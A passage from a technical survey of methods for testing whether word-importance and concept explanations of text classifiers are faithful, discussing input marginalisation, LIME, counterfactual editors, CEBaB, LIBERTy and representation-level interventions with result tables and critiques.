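| Random choice | 89.2 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 89.4 | 88.2 | 85.2 |

Both methods find words that matter far more than random ones, and they perform almost equally well. The only statistically significant difference is with 10% of words deleted, where leaving the word out did better ($p = 0.037$). With six comparisons, at least one such difference would appear about a quarter of the time if the methods were equally good. Input marginalisation also gained no clear advantage when BERT filled the gaps, which suggests that retraining removes most of the bias from a shared procedure.

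Omitting the word agreed better with human highlights than input marginalisation did on all three datasets. The F1 scores were 0.534 for omission and 0.519 for input marginalisation on film-review sentences, and 0.232 and 0.093 respectively on MultiRC. MultiRC passages average about 300 tokens, which gives BERT enough context to predict most of the hidden words. Input marginalisation marked only 6% of the tokens there, while people marked 16% and omission marked 27%.

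People mark the words that justify a label, but a classifier may use different ones. Ju and colleagues trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then removed the questions. The model kept its original answer 64.0% of the time. For many of those answers, a faithful explanation would give the question little importance, and so would differ from the explanations most human readers would give.

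Kim and colleagues compared importance scores with human judgements and found that words people had tagged as neutral averaged 0.053 under input marginalisation and 0.175 under the padding method. But many neutral words, such as "the", are easy to predict, so input marginalisation would give them low scores almost regardless of how the classifier used them.

The last test checks whether an explanation depends on the classifier. Pham and colleagues randomised the weights in the classifier's final layer and recomputed the explanations. This erases what the layer had learned, so an explanation that stays the same can't have depended on it.

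| Change after randomising | Input marginalisation | Leaving the word out |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, scores that changed sign | 62.3% | 71.4% |
| e-SNLI, scores that changed sign | 49.6% | 56.1% |
| SST-2, average change in score | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| e-SNLI, average change in score | 0.16 | 0.26 |

Pham and colleagues take the smaller changes as evidence against input marginalisation. The sign changes are weak evidence, because about half of the signs should change if the random layer is unrelated to the original, so 71.4% isn't clearly better than 62.3%. The size of the changes is more informative, although part of the gap on SST-2 may arise because input marginalisation gives smaller scores there before randomisation. On e-SNLI, the average scores started out equal, at 0.15, and input marginalisation's scores still changed much less. The formula predicts this, because randomising the classifier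 doesn't change the factor $(1-q)$.

The test can show that an explanation is bad but not that it is good, because the scores would also change a great deal if a method assigned every word a new random score each time.

### When half the words are missing

Pham and colleagues' second explanation for why the replacements didn't help is that deleting one word does little damage. Deletion lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 3.5 points on film-review sentences, 4.9 on e-SNLI and 1.1 on MultiRC. Replacing the word with BERT's suggestions lowered it by 2.2, 4.9 and 0.2 points. But accuracy is a coarse measure here, because importance scores depend on confidence. Padding the comma in the "great fun" example moved the score by nine points without changing the label.

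LIME is a harder case because its altered texts are missing about half their words on average. These fragments lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Pham and colleagues therefore made a version of LIME in which BERT fills every gap with its most likely word, and tested both versions on SST-2 by retraining, where a lower score is again better.

| Retraining test | Ordinary LIME (10%, 20%, 30% removed) | LIME with BERT replacements |
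|---|---|---|
| Words deleted | 75.5, 75.3, 77.5 | 74.0, 72.2, 70.8 |
| Words replaced by BERT | 78.1, 73.4, 70.6 | 74.1, 70.4, 70.5 |
| Words replaced by BERT trained on film reviews | 78.8, 74.5, 72.2 | 75.8, 71.3, 68.8 |

The replacements helped in all nine comparisons, although by only 0.1 points in one. The first row is the best evidence because its test deletes words, as ordinary LIME does. Ordinary LIME should have won there if sharing a procedure with the test were all that mattered.

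In that row, accuracy with ordinary LIME choosing the words rose from 75.3% to 77.5% when the researchers deleted more of them, even though removing more evidence shouldn't make classification easier. Label leakage is one possible cause. If it is the cause, the largest gain in the table, 6.6 points at 30% deleted, doesn't come only from better explanations. The gain at 20% is still three points.

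The replacements didn't bring LIME closer to human highlights. Its F1 score on film-review sentences was 0.568 without them and 0.557 with them. Guessing the missing words is also harder for BERT when half of the sentence is gone. Kim and colleagues stopped their own test at 20% of the words because BERT learned to fill gaps in text that was mostly intact.

*LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a large language model to generate more natural variants, with complete sentences in place of fragments such as "movie bad". It aims to keep the text fluent while isolating the effect of each word. These goals can conflict because a fluent sentence without "bad" usually needs another word in its place, and that word can also affect the classifier.

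### Choosing the two procedures

A test that compares explanation methods shouldn't remove words the way one of them does unless it also uses the other methods' procedures. A researcher can test every method with deletion, padding and language-model replacement, and report all the results. A method that scores best under another method's procedure, as LIME with BERT replacements did, has much stronger support than one that scores best only under its own. The researcher should also choose the procedures before seeing any scores.

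Using a different language model for the test probably isn't enough. Many of the same words are likely to be predictable to both BERT and RoBERTa, so a test that used RoBERTa's replacements could still favour explanations that used BERT's.

Recent tests of explanations for language models still differ in how they remove words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) replaces words with mask tokens, *DMDIntel* (2026) with whitespace, and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) with zero vectors. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) hides them from the model's attention. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences with a token that marks the end of a text, and reports that its method won all 40 comparisons on two datasets. These results don't show whether the method would also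 win with another filler.

Separating the procedures doesn't establish which one is right, so the central difficulty remains. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use these tests to rank methods at all, because nobody can show which modification is the faithful one.

A less drastic answer is to make the procedure part of the claim. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that importance scores for text generators have no fixed meaning until the researcher states which output they explain, which words can receive credit and what stays fixed. The test should then alter only the words that can receive credit. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a named set of interventions, such as masking words, and requires that the model be trained on texts altered in that way. Under such a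 definition, the test can legitimately match the explanation, but better results show only that the scores predict the effects of that intervention. They give no reason to prefer those scores to ones for a different intervention.

Another possibility is to cancel out the damage a filler does to any input. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, studied this for image classifiers. When they removed the most important parts first, Integrated Gradients ranked first of three methods if the filler came from random training images, and last if an image generator painted it in. They also removed the least important parts first and used the gap between the two confidence curves as the score. This gave consistent rankings across 40 ways of filling in the removed parts. The subtraction should cancel harm that a filler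 does no matter which parts it replaces, but it may not cancel the advantage of a method that chose its words using the same filler as the test, since that advantage can appear in both curves.

Input marginalisation itself could also be changed to leave the original word out of the average. This would remove the factor $(1-q)$, so the importance in the worked example would be 0.85 in both rows. Pham and colleagues object that the remaining words can be so unlikely that the text becomes unnatural again. For "hot" in "hot air balloons", BERT's next most likely word was "compressed", with a probability of 0.0001. They suggest that replacing whole phrases might work better. BERT can easily predict "hot" from "air balloons", but if all three words are missing, many other things that people prepare for takeoff could fill the gap. The score would then apply to the whole phrase and wouldn't show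 which of its words the classifier had used.

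## An editor trained to flip the model's prediction

When a language model fills a gap with a likely word, it often restores the original. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) instead use replacements meant to change the classifier's prediction. An attribution method picks the words to remove, and an editor fills the gaps with words that suit a different label. If the attribution method has found the words that affect the prediction, replacing a few of them should be enough to change it.

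Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh designed the test for autoregressive models, which learn to predict the next word from the words before it. Blanked-out text is even further from these models' original training data than from BERT's, which was full of mask tokens. The classifiers were two versions of Gemma-2b, a small model from 2024. They fine-tuned one version on each dataset and used the other, which Google had already tuned to follow instructions, without further training.

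### Widening the gaps from 10% to 50%

The editor is another autoregressive model, and they tried three: Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J. To train it, they hide a random 5% to 50% of the words in a labelled text, then show it the text with gaps, the label and the complete original. From "a clear ___ of ___" and the label "positive", for example, it would learn to produce "a clear sense of purpose". This training doesn't involve the classifier at all. The editor learns which words go with which label in the dataset, and the test then uses it as follows:

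1. The classifier labels a text, and its second choice becomes the target label.
2. An attribution method ranks the words by how much they favour the predicted label over the target.
3. The editor receives the text with the top 10% of words masked, along with the target label, and fills the gaps.
4. If the classifier's prediction doesn't change, the masked share rises to 20%, then 30%, and so on up to 50%.

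The method with the lowest average share over 200 texts counts as the most faithful. Among the methods tested, the gradient norm scores word $x_i$ as

$$S(x_i) = \big\|\nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big)\big\|$$

where $q$ is the classifier's output for a label, $y_t$ is the predicted label and $y_f$ is the target. The score is high if a small change to the numbers representing the word would greatly shift the balance between the two labels. Erasure instead sets those numbers to zero and measures the shift. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the numbers themselves, and KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on many altered versions of the text.

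### Likelihood as a check on naturalness

To check whether the edited texts looked natural, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used Gemma to calculate how probable each one was. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the original texts, so the check would flag about 1% of unaltered texts. The table gives the percentage flagged for the instruction-tuned model on SST-2, averaged over the five masking levels. Each column corresponds to an attribution method used to choose the words.

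| Replacement | Gradient norm | Erasure | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B editor | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B editor | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-J editor | 8.3 | 10.9 | 6.4 |
| Words erased | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Unknown-word token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |

By this measure, the editors' texts were much more natural than the others, although GPT-J's were flagged several times as often as the originals. Erasing the words selected by KernelSHAP made texts far less natural than erasing those selected by the gradient norm. An ordinary deletion test would therefore compare the two methods using texts that differ greatly in naturalness.

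For the fine-tuned model, by contrast, the check flagged at most 3.4% of SST-2 texts with any kind of replacement, and none of those in which mask tokens replaced the words chosen by the gradient norm. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuned models are more resilient to altered inputs, but they also say that fine-tuning removes some of the general linguistic knowledge needed to detect them. A sentence full of mask tokens isn't normal English, so a model that rates it as normal is probably a poor detector, and the low figures don't show that its predictions on such sentences are reliable.

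### Which methods needed the least masking

These are the results for the fine-tuned model on SST-2 with the Pythia-1.4B editor.

| Words chosen by | Average share masked | Texts flipped | Average share masked in flipped texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5% | 67.5% | 26% |
| Erasure | 35.5% | 56.5% | 24% |
| Gradient × input | 40.5% | 32.0% | 20% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 22.0% | 23% |
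| Random choice | 44.6% | 22.5% | 26% |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7% | 18.5% | 27% |

The gradient norm and erasure clearly beat random choice. Integrated Gradients did worse than random choice, with 37 of 200 texts flipped against 45, but that difference could easily be chance. The researchers also computed Integrated Gradients with only five steps, so a more accurate version might do better.

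With the other two editors, the gradient norm also ranked first, erasure second and gradient × input third, and only the order of the bottom three changed. When the methods are ranked by average score, the rank correlation between any two editors is between 0.82 and 0.96, where 1 means the same order. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also ranked the methods separately for each text. With the fine-tuned model, these rankings agreed well whether tokens were changed by an editor, erased or replaced with meaningless tokens. With the instruction-tuned model, only the rankings from the editors agreed well with one another.

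This agreement is an advantage over the other replacements, but it doesn't show that the ranking is correct, because all three editors learned from the same texts and labels and may therefore insert similar words.

The editors also disagree on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories. With the instruction-tuned model, KernelSHAP needed the least masking when GPT-J filled the gaps, but random choice needed the least with either Pythia editor. The rank correlation between GPT-J and Pythia-1.4B was only about 0.4. No method consistently beat random choice, which Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take as a sign that attribution methods work less well on general-purpose models. Alternatively, the test may have had too few successes to separate the methods, since no combination of method and editor flipped the prediction on more than 21.5% of these articles.

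### What the 50% cap hides

Texts that never flip enter the average as 50%. If $F$ is the share of texts that flipped and $m$ is the average masking in those texts, the reported average is

$$A = F m + 50(1 - F)$$

The last column of the SST-2 results comes from solving this equation for $m$. Successful edits took about 26% masking with both the gradient norm and random choice. The gap of 11 points between their averages therefore comes almost entirely from how many texts flipped within the limit. (The gradient norm probably also flipped harder texts, so equal masking among the successes doesn't mean that its choices were no better.)

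The cap may make the gap look smaller than it is. If every remaining text had needed 80% masking, the averages would have been 43% for the gradient norm and 68% for random choice, a gap of 25 points. But removing the cap isn't a good solution, because an editor that fills in 80% of a review is mostly writing a new one.

Average masking can also rank the methods differently from the flip rate. On IMDB reviews, with the instruction-tuned model and GPT-J, random choice flipped 55.5% of the texts and the gradient norm only 44.0%. Yet the gradient norm had the lower average masking, 44.0% against 45.8%, because the texts it flipped needed fewer gaps. Reporting the share of texts flipped at each masking level would show both differences.

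A stronger editor could create the opposite problem. If it could flip almost any text by filling 10% of the words, every attribution method would score close to 10%. *FitCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) had Qwen2.5-72B write counterfactuals for SST-2, with and without a list of the words that an attribution method ranked as important. The model flipped 95.0% to 96.5% of the labels with the list and 93.5% to 96.0% without it. These results don't transfer directly to a test with fixed gaps, because the editor could change any word and the same language model judged the new labels.

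The protocol also needs a second label to flip the prediction to, which open-ended text generation doesn't have. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests explanations of generated text by instead removing the sentences they select. Removal has a limited effect with every method, the paper notes, because a model can still write plausible text from what it learned in training.

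### Inserting a cue into an unimportant gap

A flipped prediction doesn't show that the masked words mattered. Suppose a classifier labels "A quiet story about two gifted brothers" positive because of "gifted", but an attribution method marks "quiet". The editor, given the target label "negative", replaces "quiet" with "dreadful", and the prediction flips. The protocol counts the flip as a success for the method, even though "quiet" had no influence on the original prediction. If the method had marked "about", few replacements would have fit, and the prediction would probably have stayed the same.

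The earlier paper *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) used an editor to explain individual predictions by finding a small change that reverses them. On IMDB reviews, nearly all the edits succeeded whether or not the editor received target labels, but the labels made the edits much smaller. The average edit changed 36.9% of the words when the editor had no labels in either training or use, and 17.3% when it had them in both. The amount of editing needed therefore depends heavily on the editor, even when the classifier is the same.

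In one of their examples, changing "7/10" to "4/10" made a RoBERTa classifier call a review negative, although the rest of it was full of praise. This edit is a good explanation because it shows that the classifier relied on the rating. If an editor instead replaced some other word with "4/10", the flip would reveal the same fault but would not show whether the replaced word mattered.

Ross and colleagues also deliberately planted a flaw in 10% of the training data for a reading-comprehension model by putting the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the correct answer. The phrase then appeared in 17.2% of the edits that changed the model's answers, including edits to passages that hadn't contained it. Ross and colleagues consider this an advantage, since highlighting words in the original passage can't reveal a phrase that isn't there. But it is a problem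 when edits are used to test an attribution method, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh do, because the inserted phrase can flip the prediction regardless of what the method found. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that their editor may exploit shortcuts the classifier has learned.

This may favour the gradient norm in particular. It measures how sensitive the prediction is to a change in a word, which is close to identifying where an editor should put a cue. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP instead try to measure how much the existing word contributed. But erasure also measures the effect of losing the existing word, and it did nearly as well as the gradient norm, so this difference can't explain the whole ranking.

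### Why likelihood misses the cue

The naturalness check measures how likely a text is, not which label its words correlate with. It wouldn't catch "dreadful", because "a dreadful story" is ordinary English.

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) tested whether a language model's likelihoods could separate ordinary IMDB film reviews from those that Kaushik and colleagues' workers had edited to flip the label. GPT-2, trained on the ordinary reviews, scored 53.5 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A simple classifier trained on the words in both groups scored 77.5, so the groups differed in vocabulary in ways that the likelihoods did not capture.

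An artefact can even raise a text's likelihood. Another test set contained inference examples with "and true is true" added five times to the premise. GPT-2 usually gave these a higher likelihood than normal examples, because repetition is easy to predict. Machine-written edits can also be unusually predictable. In the *FitCF* experiments, the original SST-2 sentences had an average perplexity of 310 (lower means more predictable), but the edits written by Llama 3 8B with the full method averaged between 151 and 162. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's check flags only texts that are too improbable, so it would miss this difference.

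A better check for cues would count the words that the editor inserts for each target label. Ravuru and Srivastava find patterns in training data by testing each pattern's association with a label on one part of the data, correcting for the number of tests, and keeping only the patterns that pass again on the rest. The same procedure, applied to the editor's insertions, would show whether a few words such as "dreadful" account for most of the flips.

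### Random gaps and the original label

Random masking keeps the classifier, the editor and the target label the same and changes only how the masked words are chosen. On SST-2, the Pythia-1.4B editor flipped the prediction for 22.5% of texts with random masking, which shows what it could do without information about which words mattered. It flipped 67.5% when the words were chosen by gradient norm, so the editor's skill alone can't explain the higher rate.

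Random gaps often fall on words like "the" and "of", where a strong cue rarely fits. An attribution method could beat random gaps just by preferring adjectives, even if its choices had nothing to do with the classifier. A stricter control would mask random words with the same parts of speech as the ones the method chose. Another would choose words using importance scores from a different classifier. If these controls worked as well as the attribution method, the test would be finding good places for cues in general, rather than the words this classifier used.

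Neither control separates the effect of the target label from the effect of rewriting the text. Having the editor fill the same gaps again with the *original* label could separate them. This requires no new training, since the editor already learned to complete texts from their own labels. The table gives the share of predictions that flip in an invented example with masking fixed at 20%.

| Words chosen by | Opposing label | Original label | Difference |
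|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60% | 25% | 35 points |
| Method B | 50% | 5% | 45 points |
| Random choice | 30% | 5% | 25 points |

Method A scores highest in the usual comparison, but a quarter of its texts flip even when the editor is trying to preserve the label, perhaps because the method picks names or unusual words that the editor replaces badly. After subtracting these flips, method B scores highest. In the random row, a cue for the opposing label accounts for 25 points even though the gaps are arbitrary, so method B gains about 20 points from choosing the right places.

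The subtraction can also remove real evidence, since changing "superb" to "decent" keeps the label but may still flip the prediction. Someone should therefore read a sample of the texts that flip when the editor is given the original label. Holding the masking level constant also matters, because the usual procedure stops at the first successful flip for the opposing label, which would give the two labels an unequal number of attempts.

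These controls make the comparison fairer, but a direct test of the protocol needs cases where the right answer is known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create such cases for explanations written in sentences in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. They modify a model so that one explanation is known to be faithful and another unfaithful. Ross and colleagues' planted phrase could do the same for word scores. On passages where the phrase determines the answer, the protocol should rank a method that marks the phrase above one that marks other words.

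## Human and machine rewrites as the standard for concept explanations

Attribution methods score individual words, but people often want to know how a broader concept affected a prediction. A restaurant owner might ask how much the comments on food affected a review's predicted star rating, regardless of their wording. A concept explanation estimates how much the prediction would change if one concept, such as food quality, changed and the rest of the text changed only where that would affect it. Researchers usually check the estimate by rewriting the text with the concept changed and running the model again, so any flaw in the rewrite also affects the check.

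Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define the effect for a single text. Let $x$ be a review, $u$ the circumstances behind it and $c'$ the new value of concept $C$. For a model $f$, the individual causal concept effect is

$$\text{ICaCE}_f(x, c') = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(C=c',\, U=u)\big] - f(x)$$

The operator $do$ means that someone sets the concept to $c'$ rather than collecting reviews that already have that value. Restaurants with good food often have good service too, so simply comparing reviews would mix the two effects. The expectation averages over the reviews the same diner might have written if the food had been different. In practice, researchers use one rewritten text $\tilde{x}$ and calculate $f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)$.

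### When a rewrite changes more than the concept

Suppose a language model rewrites a typo-filled review, changing its opinion of the food from negative to positive. The model also fixes the typos, and in this invented example the classifier gives tidy text an extra 0.3 stars.

| Text | Predicted stars |
|---|---|
| Original: bad food, typos | 2.0 |
| Ideal edit: good food, typos | 3.5 |
| Actual rewrite: good food, no typos | 3.8 |
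| Rewrite changed back: bad food, no typos | 2.3 |

The true effect is 1.5 stars, but comparing the original with the actual rewrite gives 1.8. If the original had praised the food, the same habit would have given 1.2. Averaging over both kinds of review could cancel the two errors, but the estimated effect for each review would still be wrong. A change in tone or length causes the same problem if the classifier responds to it.

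Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) remove this kind of bias in *RATE* by comparing the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite. In the example, both texts are now tidy, so the difference is $3.8 - 2.3 = 1.5$. They developed the method for reward models and also used it to look for unwanted changes. When they reversed the sentiment of answers and then reversed it back, the rewards didn't return to their original distribution, so the rewriter must have changed something else.

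Reber and colleagues prove that rewriting twice gives the right effect on average if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and shift the score by the same amount whatever the concept's value. When these conditions don't hold, the method may still work, but it can fail. If the rewriter adds a warm closing line whenever it rewrites the food as good and removes it whenever it rewrites the food as bad, both comparisons include the line's influence on the score in the measured effect of food. The rewriter has then added a correlation between the food and the closing line, like the one involving "not" in the invented film reviews, and a second rewrite doesn't remove it.

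### CEBaB's restaurant reviews

To build CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to edit what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise, so that the aspect became positive, negative or not mentioned. In their toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and the overall rating falls from four stars to two. The dataset contains 15,089 texts. Each edit aims to change one aspect, and the overall rating may change as a result, unlike human edits made specifically to flip a label.

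Five workers labelled every aspect of each text, and five gave it an overall star rating. The majority label matched the editor's goal for 99% of the edited aspects. The main comparisons use only pairs whose labels differ in one aspect, which removes most edits that accidentally changed the service as well as the food. But the labels don't cover tone, length or grammar, and *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes the rewrites as approximate counterfactuals.

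A BERT model trained on the original reviews reacted to the edits much as people did. Changing a review's description of the food from negative to positive raised the model's predicted rating by an average of 1.90 stars, compared with 1.84 for human raters. The same change for service raised ratings by 1.42 and 0.98 stars, respectively, so the model seems to give service more weight than people do.

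To test an explanation method, Abraham and colleagues compared its estimate of how a human edit to each review would change the model's output with the actual change. They measured the error in the effect's direction, its size, and both together. A simple baseline did best overall. It predicts the four aspect labels of the review being explained, finds another original review with the labels that the edited version should have, and compares the model's outputs for the two reviews. Most of the more sophisticated methods, several of which examine the model's internal representations, couldn't beat it.

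### Rewriting a review or finding a similar one

*Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon et al., 2023) presents two ways to estimate a concept's effect without a human edit. One prompts a language model to change the concept while keeping other relevant concepts fixed. The other, matching, searches existing texts for one with the new value of the concept that otherwise resembles the original. Matching can be up to 1,000 times faster, but it depends on a suitable text being available.

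For matching, they trained a model to represent similar texts as nearby vectors. The model learned to place a review close to ChatGPT rewrites that changed the right concept and to real reviews with suitable labels, and further from rewrites that changed the wrong concept and reviews with the wrong labels.

They then explained five sentiment classifiers, including BERT and two Llama 2 models, and averaged the three CEBaB errors over 24 kinds of concept change. A T5 model trained on CEBaB's human edits had the lowest error, 0.28. ChatGPT's error was 0.30 with worked examples and 0.32 without them. The trained matching model's error was 0.52, and choosing a random review with the new concept value gave an error of 0.66. Adding the human-edited versions to the texts available for matching reduced the trained matching model's error to 0.09. The matching model could therefore pick out the right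 text when it was available, but the original collection rarely contained a close enough one.

Averaging over ten rewrites or matches lowered the error of every method. Averaging reduces random variation between texts, but it can't remove an unwanted change that all ten rewrites share. Gat and colleagues' proof that approximate counterfactuals rank concepts in the right order has the same limitation. It assumes that the counterfactuals give the right prediction on average, which is false if a rewriter's unwanted changes consistently push the prediction in one direction.

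### LIBERTy's specified causes

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that nobody knows the process that produced CEBaB's reviews, so its human edits can only approximate the true effects. They instead built three datasets from causal models they wrote themselves. One contains nurse interviews with a workplace violence label, another patients' descriptions of their symptoms, and the third job applicants' personal statements.

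Each dataset has at least eight concepts, and equations specify how they affect one another. For job applicants, education $E$ depends on codes for race $R$, age $A$ and gender $G$, and volunteering $V$ depends on education and socioeconomic status $S$:

$$E = \text{round}\big(0.4(R+A+G) + \varepsilon_E\big), \qquad V = \text{round}\big(0.2E + 0.3S + \varepsilon_V\big)$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms are random noise. The full equations also keep each result within its permitted range. Toker and colleagues don't claim that these equations describe the real job market.

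A female applicant ($G=0$) with $R=1$, $A=1$, $S=1$, $\varepsilon_E=0.4$ and $\varepsilon_V=-0.15$ has a bachelor's degree ($E=1$) and no volunteering ($V=0$). Changing gender to male ($G=1$) while keeping the noise fixed raises $E$ to 2, a master's degree, which in turn raises $V$ to 1, so one intervention changes three concepts. $S$ also depends on education, but with average noise it stays at 1 here.

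GPT-4o then writes a text from the full list of concept values, a persona with details such as the applicant's motivation, and a template based on real personal statements. To produce the counterfactual, it writes a new text from the updated concept values with the same persona and template. It always chooses the most likely next word, so random sampling adds no differences between the two texts.

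Toker and colleagues explained three small models trained on this data, as well as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o without extra training. The order score in the table is the share of the model's output probabilities for which an explanation correctly ranks the effects of two concept changes. Random guesses should score about 0.5. The CEBaB figures come from Gat and colleagues, who used different classifiers and one rewrite or match per estimate.

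| Method | CEBaB error | LIBERTy error | LIBERTy order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching by predicted concepts | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general similarity | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with a model trained to predict the label | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The ranking is almost exactly reversed. Part of the best method's lead on LIBERTy comes from its similarity to one of the models it explained. The method matches texts using a trained DeBERTa model, and its error was 0.16 when it explained a DeBERTa classifier. When it explained GPT-4o, its error was 0.48, compared with 0.52 for the next best method and 0.58 for rewriting.

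### Do human edits only test imitation?

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the fact that people and language models both usually change as little of the text as possible when they edit. They argue that CEBaB therefore measures how well a method imitates human editing, not how well it estimates causal effects. The T5 result fits this explanation, since T5 was trained on human edits and did better than the much larger ChatGPT.

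CEBaB scores a rewrite by the change in the classifier's output rather than by its resemblance to the human version, so a differently worded rewrite can still do well. Rewriting also has a legitimate advantage over matching, because a rewrite, unlike a matched review, keeps the original review's other details. The human edits weren't always minimal. On a scale where 0 means no change, the distribution of edit sizes had peaks around 0.28 and 0.77.

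More importantly, a minimal edit measures a different causal effect from LIBERTy's counterfactual. Suppose a hiring model raises an applicant's score by 2 points when the text describes a man instead of a woman, and by 10 points for a master's degree. Changing only the earlier applicant's gender gives an effect of 2 points. LIBERTy's counterfactual also adds the master's degree, so its effect is 12 points, assuming that volunteering makes no difference and the gender and degree effects add up.

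An auditor checking whether the model treats identical applications differently needs the first figure, the direct effect. Someone asking how the score would differ if the applicant had been a man from birth needs the second, the total effect. In CEBaB's causal model, the four aspects don't affect one another, so the two effects are the same and a minimal edit is appropriate.

Researchers can prompt a language model for either a total or a direct effect. Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to weaken the cough in a patient's message and stated in the prompt that a cough could affect a sore throat. One of the two published rewrites also made the sore throat milder, while the other left it essentially unchanged. Even a good language model can't reliably reproduce LIBERTy's total effects from such a prompt, because it doesn't have the equations or the noise values.

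This difference probably doesn't explain most of the reversal. In the symptom dataset, only light sensitivity and nasal congestion affect another symptom, so a minimal edit should usually change the right concepts. Yet rewriting did worst there, with an error of 0.67 and an order score of 0.36. A score so far below chance also suggests a systematic problem, such as the scoring of ties, not just inaccurate estimates.

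On the job applications, Toker and colleagues compared four prompts for Gemini 1.5 Pro, their rewriter. They say the best one let dependent concepts change, and they used it in the main comparison. But in their own figures, the prompt that told Gemini to keep all other concepts fixed did better, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57 and an order score of 0.58 against 0.54. Gemini may have guessed the dependent changes wrongly. Even the better prompt did much worse than the best matching method, so using it wouldn't have changed the winner.

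### GPT-4o's habits in the reference texts

More of the reversal may come from how GPT-4o writes counterfactuals. It writes each one from scratch, and even without random sampling, a small change to the concept list can change the wording throughout the text.

One published example removes slight weakness from a patient's symptoms. The new version no longer mentions fatigue, but adds that the patient finds it difficult to keep up with the "youthful energy" of a niece and nephew. Another example changes a nurse's gender and department. The new interview also omits the nurse's name, reorders the questions and describes the nurse's training differently, although the licence type stays the same.

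Toker and colleagues answer that GPT-4o is part of the process they defined, so its counterfactuals are correct for that process. This is true by definition, but the concept's measured effect then includes the classifier's response to GPT-4o's writing habits. For example, if GPT-4o writes more warmly about female nurses, a classifier that responds to warmth will seem to respond to gender. The measured effect may therefore not hold for text written by people.

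Matching also has an advantage on these data because it retrieves other texts that GPT-4o wrote by the same procedure, while Gemini's rewrites introduce its own style. This advantage may be larger on the symptom dataset, because GPT-4o receives symptoms already put into words, and phrases such as "intense feverishness" appear in both published versions. A classifier trained on many such texts could learn the stock phrases and react less to Gemini's wording. This hypothesis would explain why rewriting did so badly on a dataset with few dependent concepts.

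The reverse happened in a smaller benchmark by Gat and colleagues, where GPT-4 wrote the reference texts by editing tweets. ChatGPT's rewrites had an error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 for the matching methods. As with BERT's word replacements, a method seems to do better when the reference texts were produced in a similar way.

Thirteen annotators rated pairs of LIBERTy's texts on how plausibly the same person could have written both if one concept had been different, and the average was 4.44 out of 5. But such ratings can't reveal a pattern that appears only across the dataset. The annotators also found only 84.7% of the specified concept values in the job applications, so some interventions may not be reflected in the text.

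A better check would have GPT-4o rewrite each text from the same concept values listed in a different order. Any change in the classifier's prediction would come from the writing alone. If these changes were nearly as large as the reported concept effects, the rankings would mean little. Repeating the test with a different language model would show which rankings depend on GPT-4o.

### Changing the representation instead of the text

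Another approach avoids writing altogether by changing the vector that represents a text inside the model. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, divide this vector into two parts. A linear model can predict the concept from one part, $x^{\parallel}$, but not from the other, $x^{\perp}$. To set concept $Z$ to the value $z$, they keep $x^{\perp}$ and replace $x^{\parallel}$ with the value expected for a text that has the same $x^{\perp}$ and in which $Z$ equals $z$:

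$$x_{Z \leftarrow z} = \big(W(z)\,x^{\perp} + b(z),\;\; x^{\perp}\big)$$

They estimate $W(z)$ and $b(z)$ by linear regression on real texts with that concept value, then run the classifier on the new vector. This takes little compute and avoids an editor's unrelated changes, such as adding a favourite word or fixing typos.

The method assumes that the concept's information is linear and that changing the concept leaves $x^{\perp}$ alone. Its causal interpretation also assumes that the vectors are normally distributed for each concept value. The method can still mix concepts that occur together. If reviews that praise the service usually praise the food as well, $x^{\parallel}$ for service will contain some information about food, and the intervention will change both.

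The CEBaB results show signs of this problem. The table gives the average change in predicted stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Human edits | Counterfactual representations |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.83 | 2.15 |
| Service | 1.36 | 2.02 |
| Ambiance | 1.24 | 1.73 |
| Noise | 0.73 | 0.53 |

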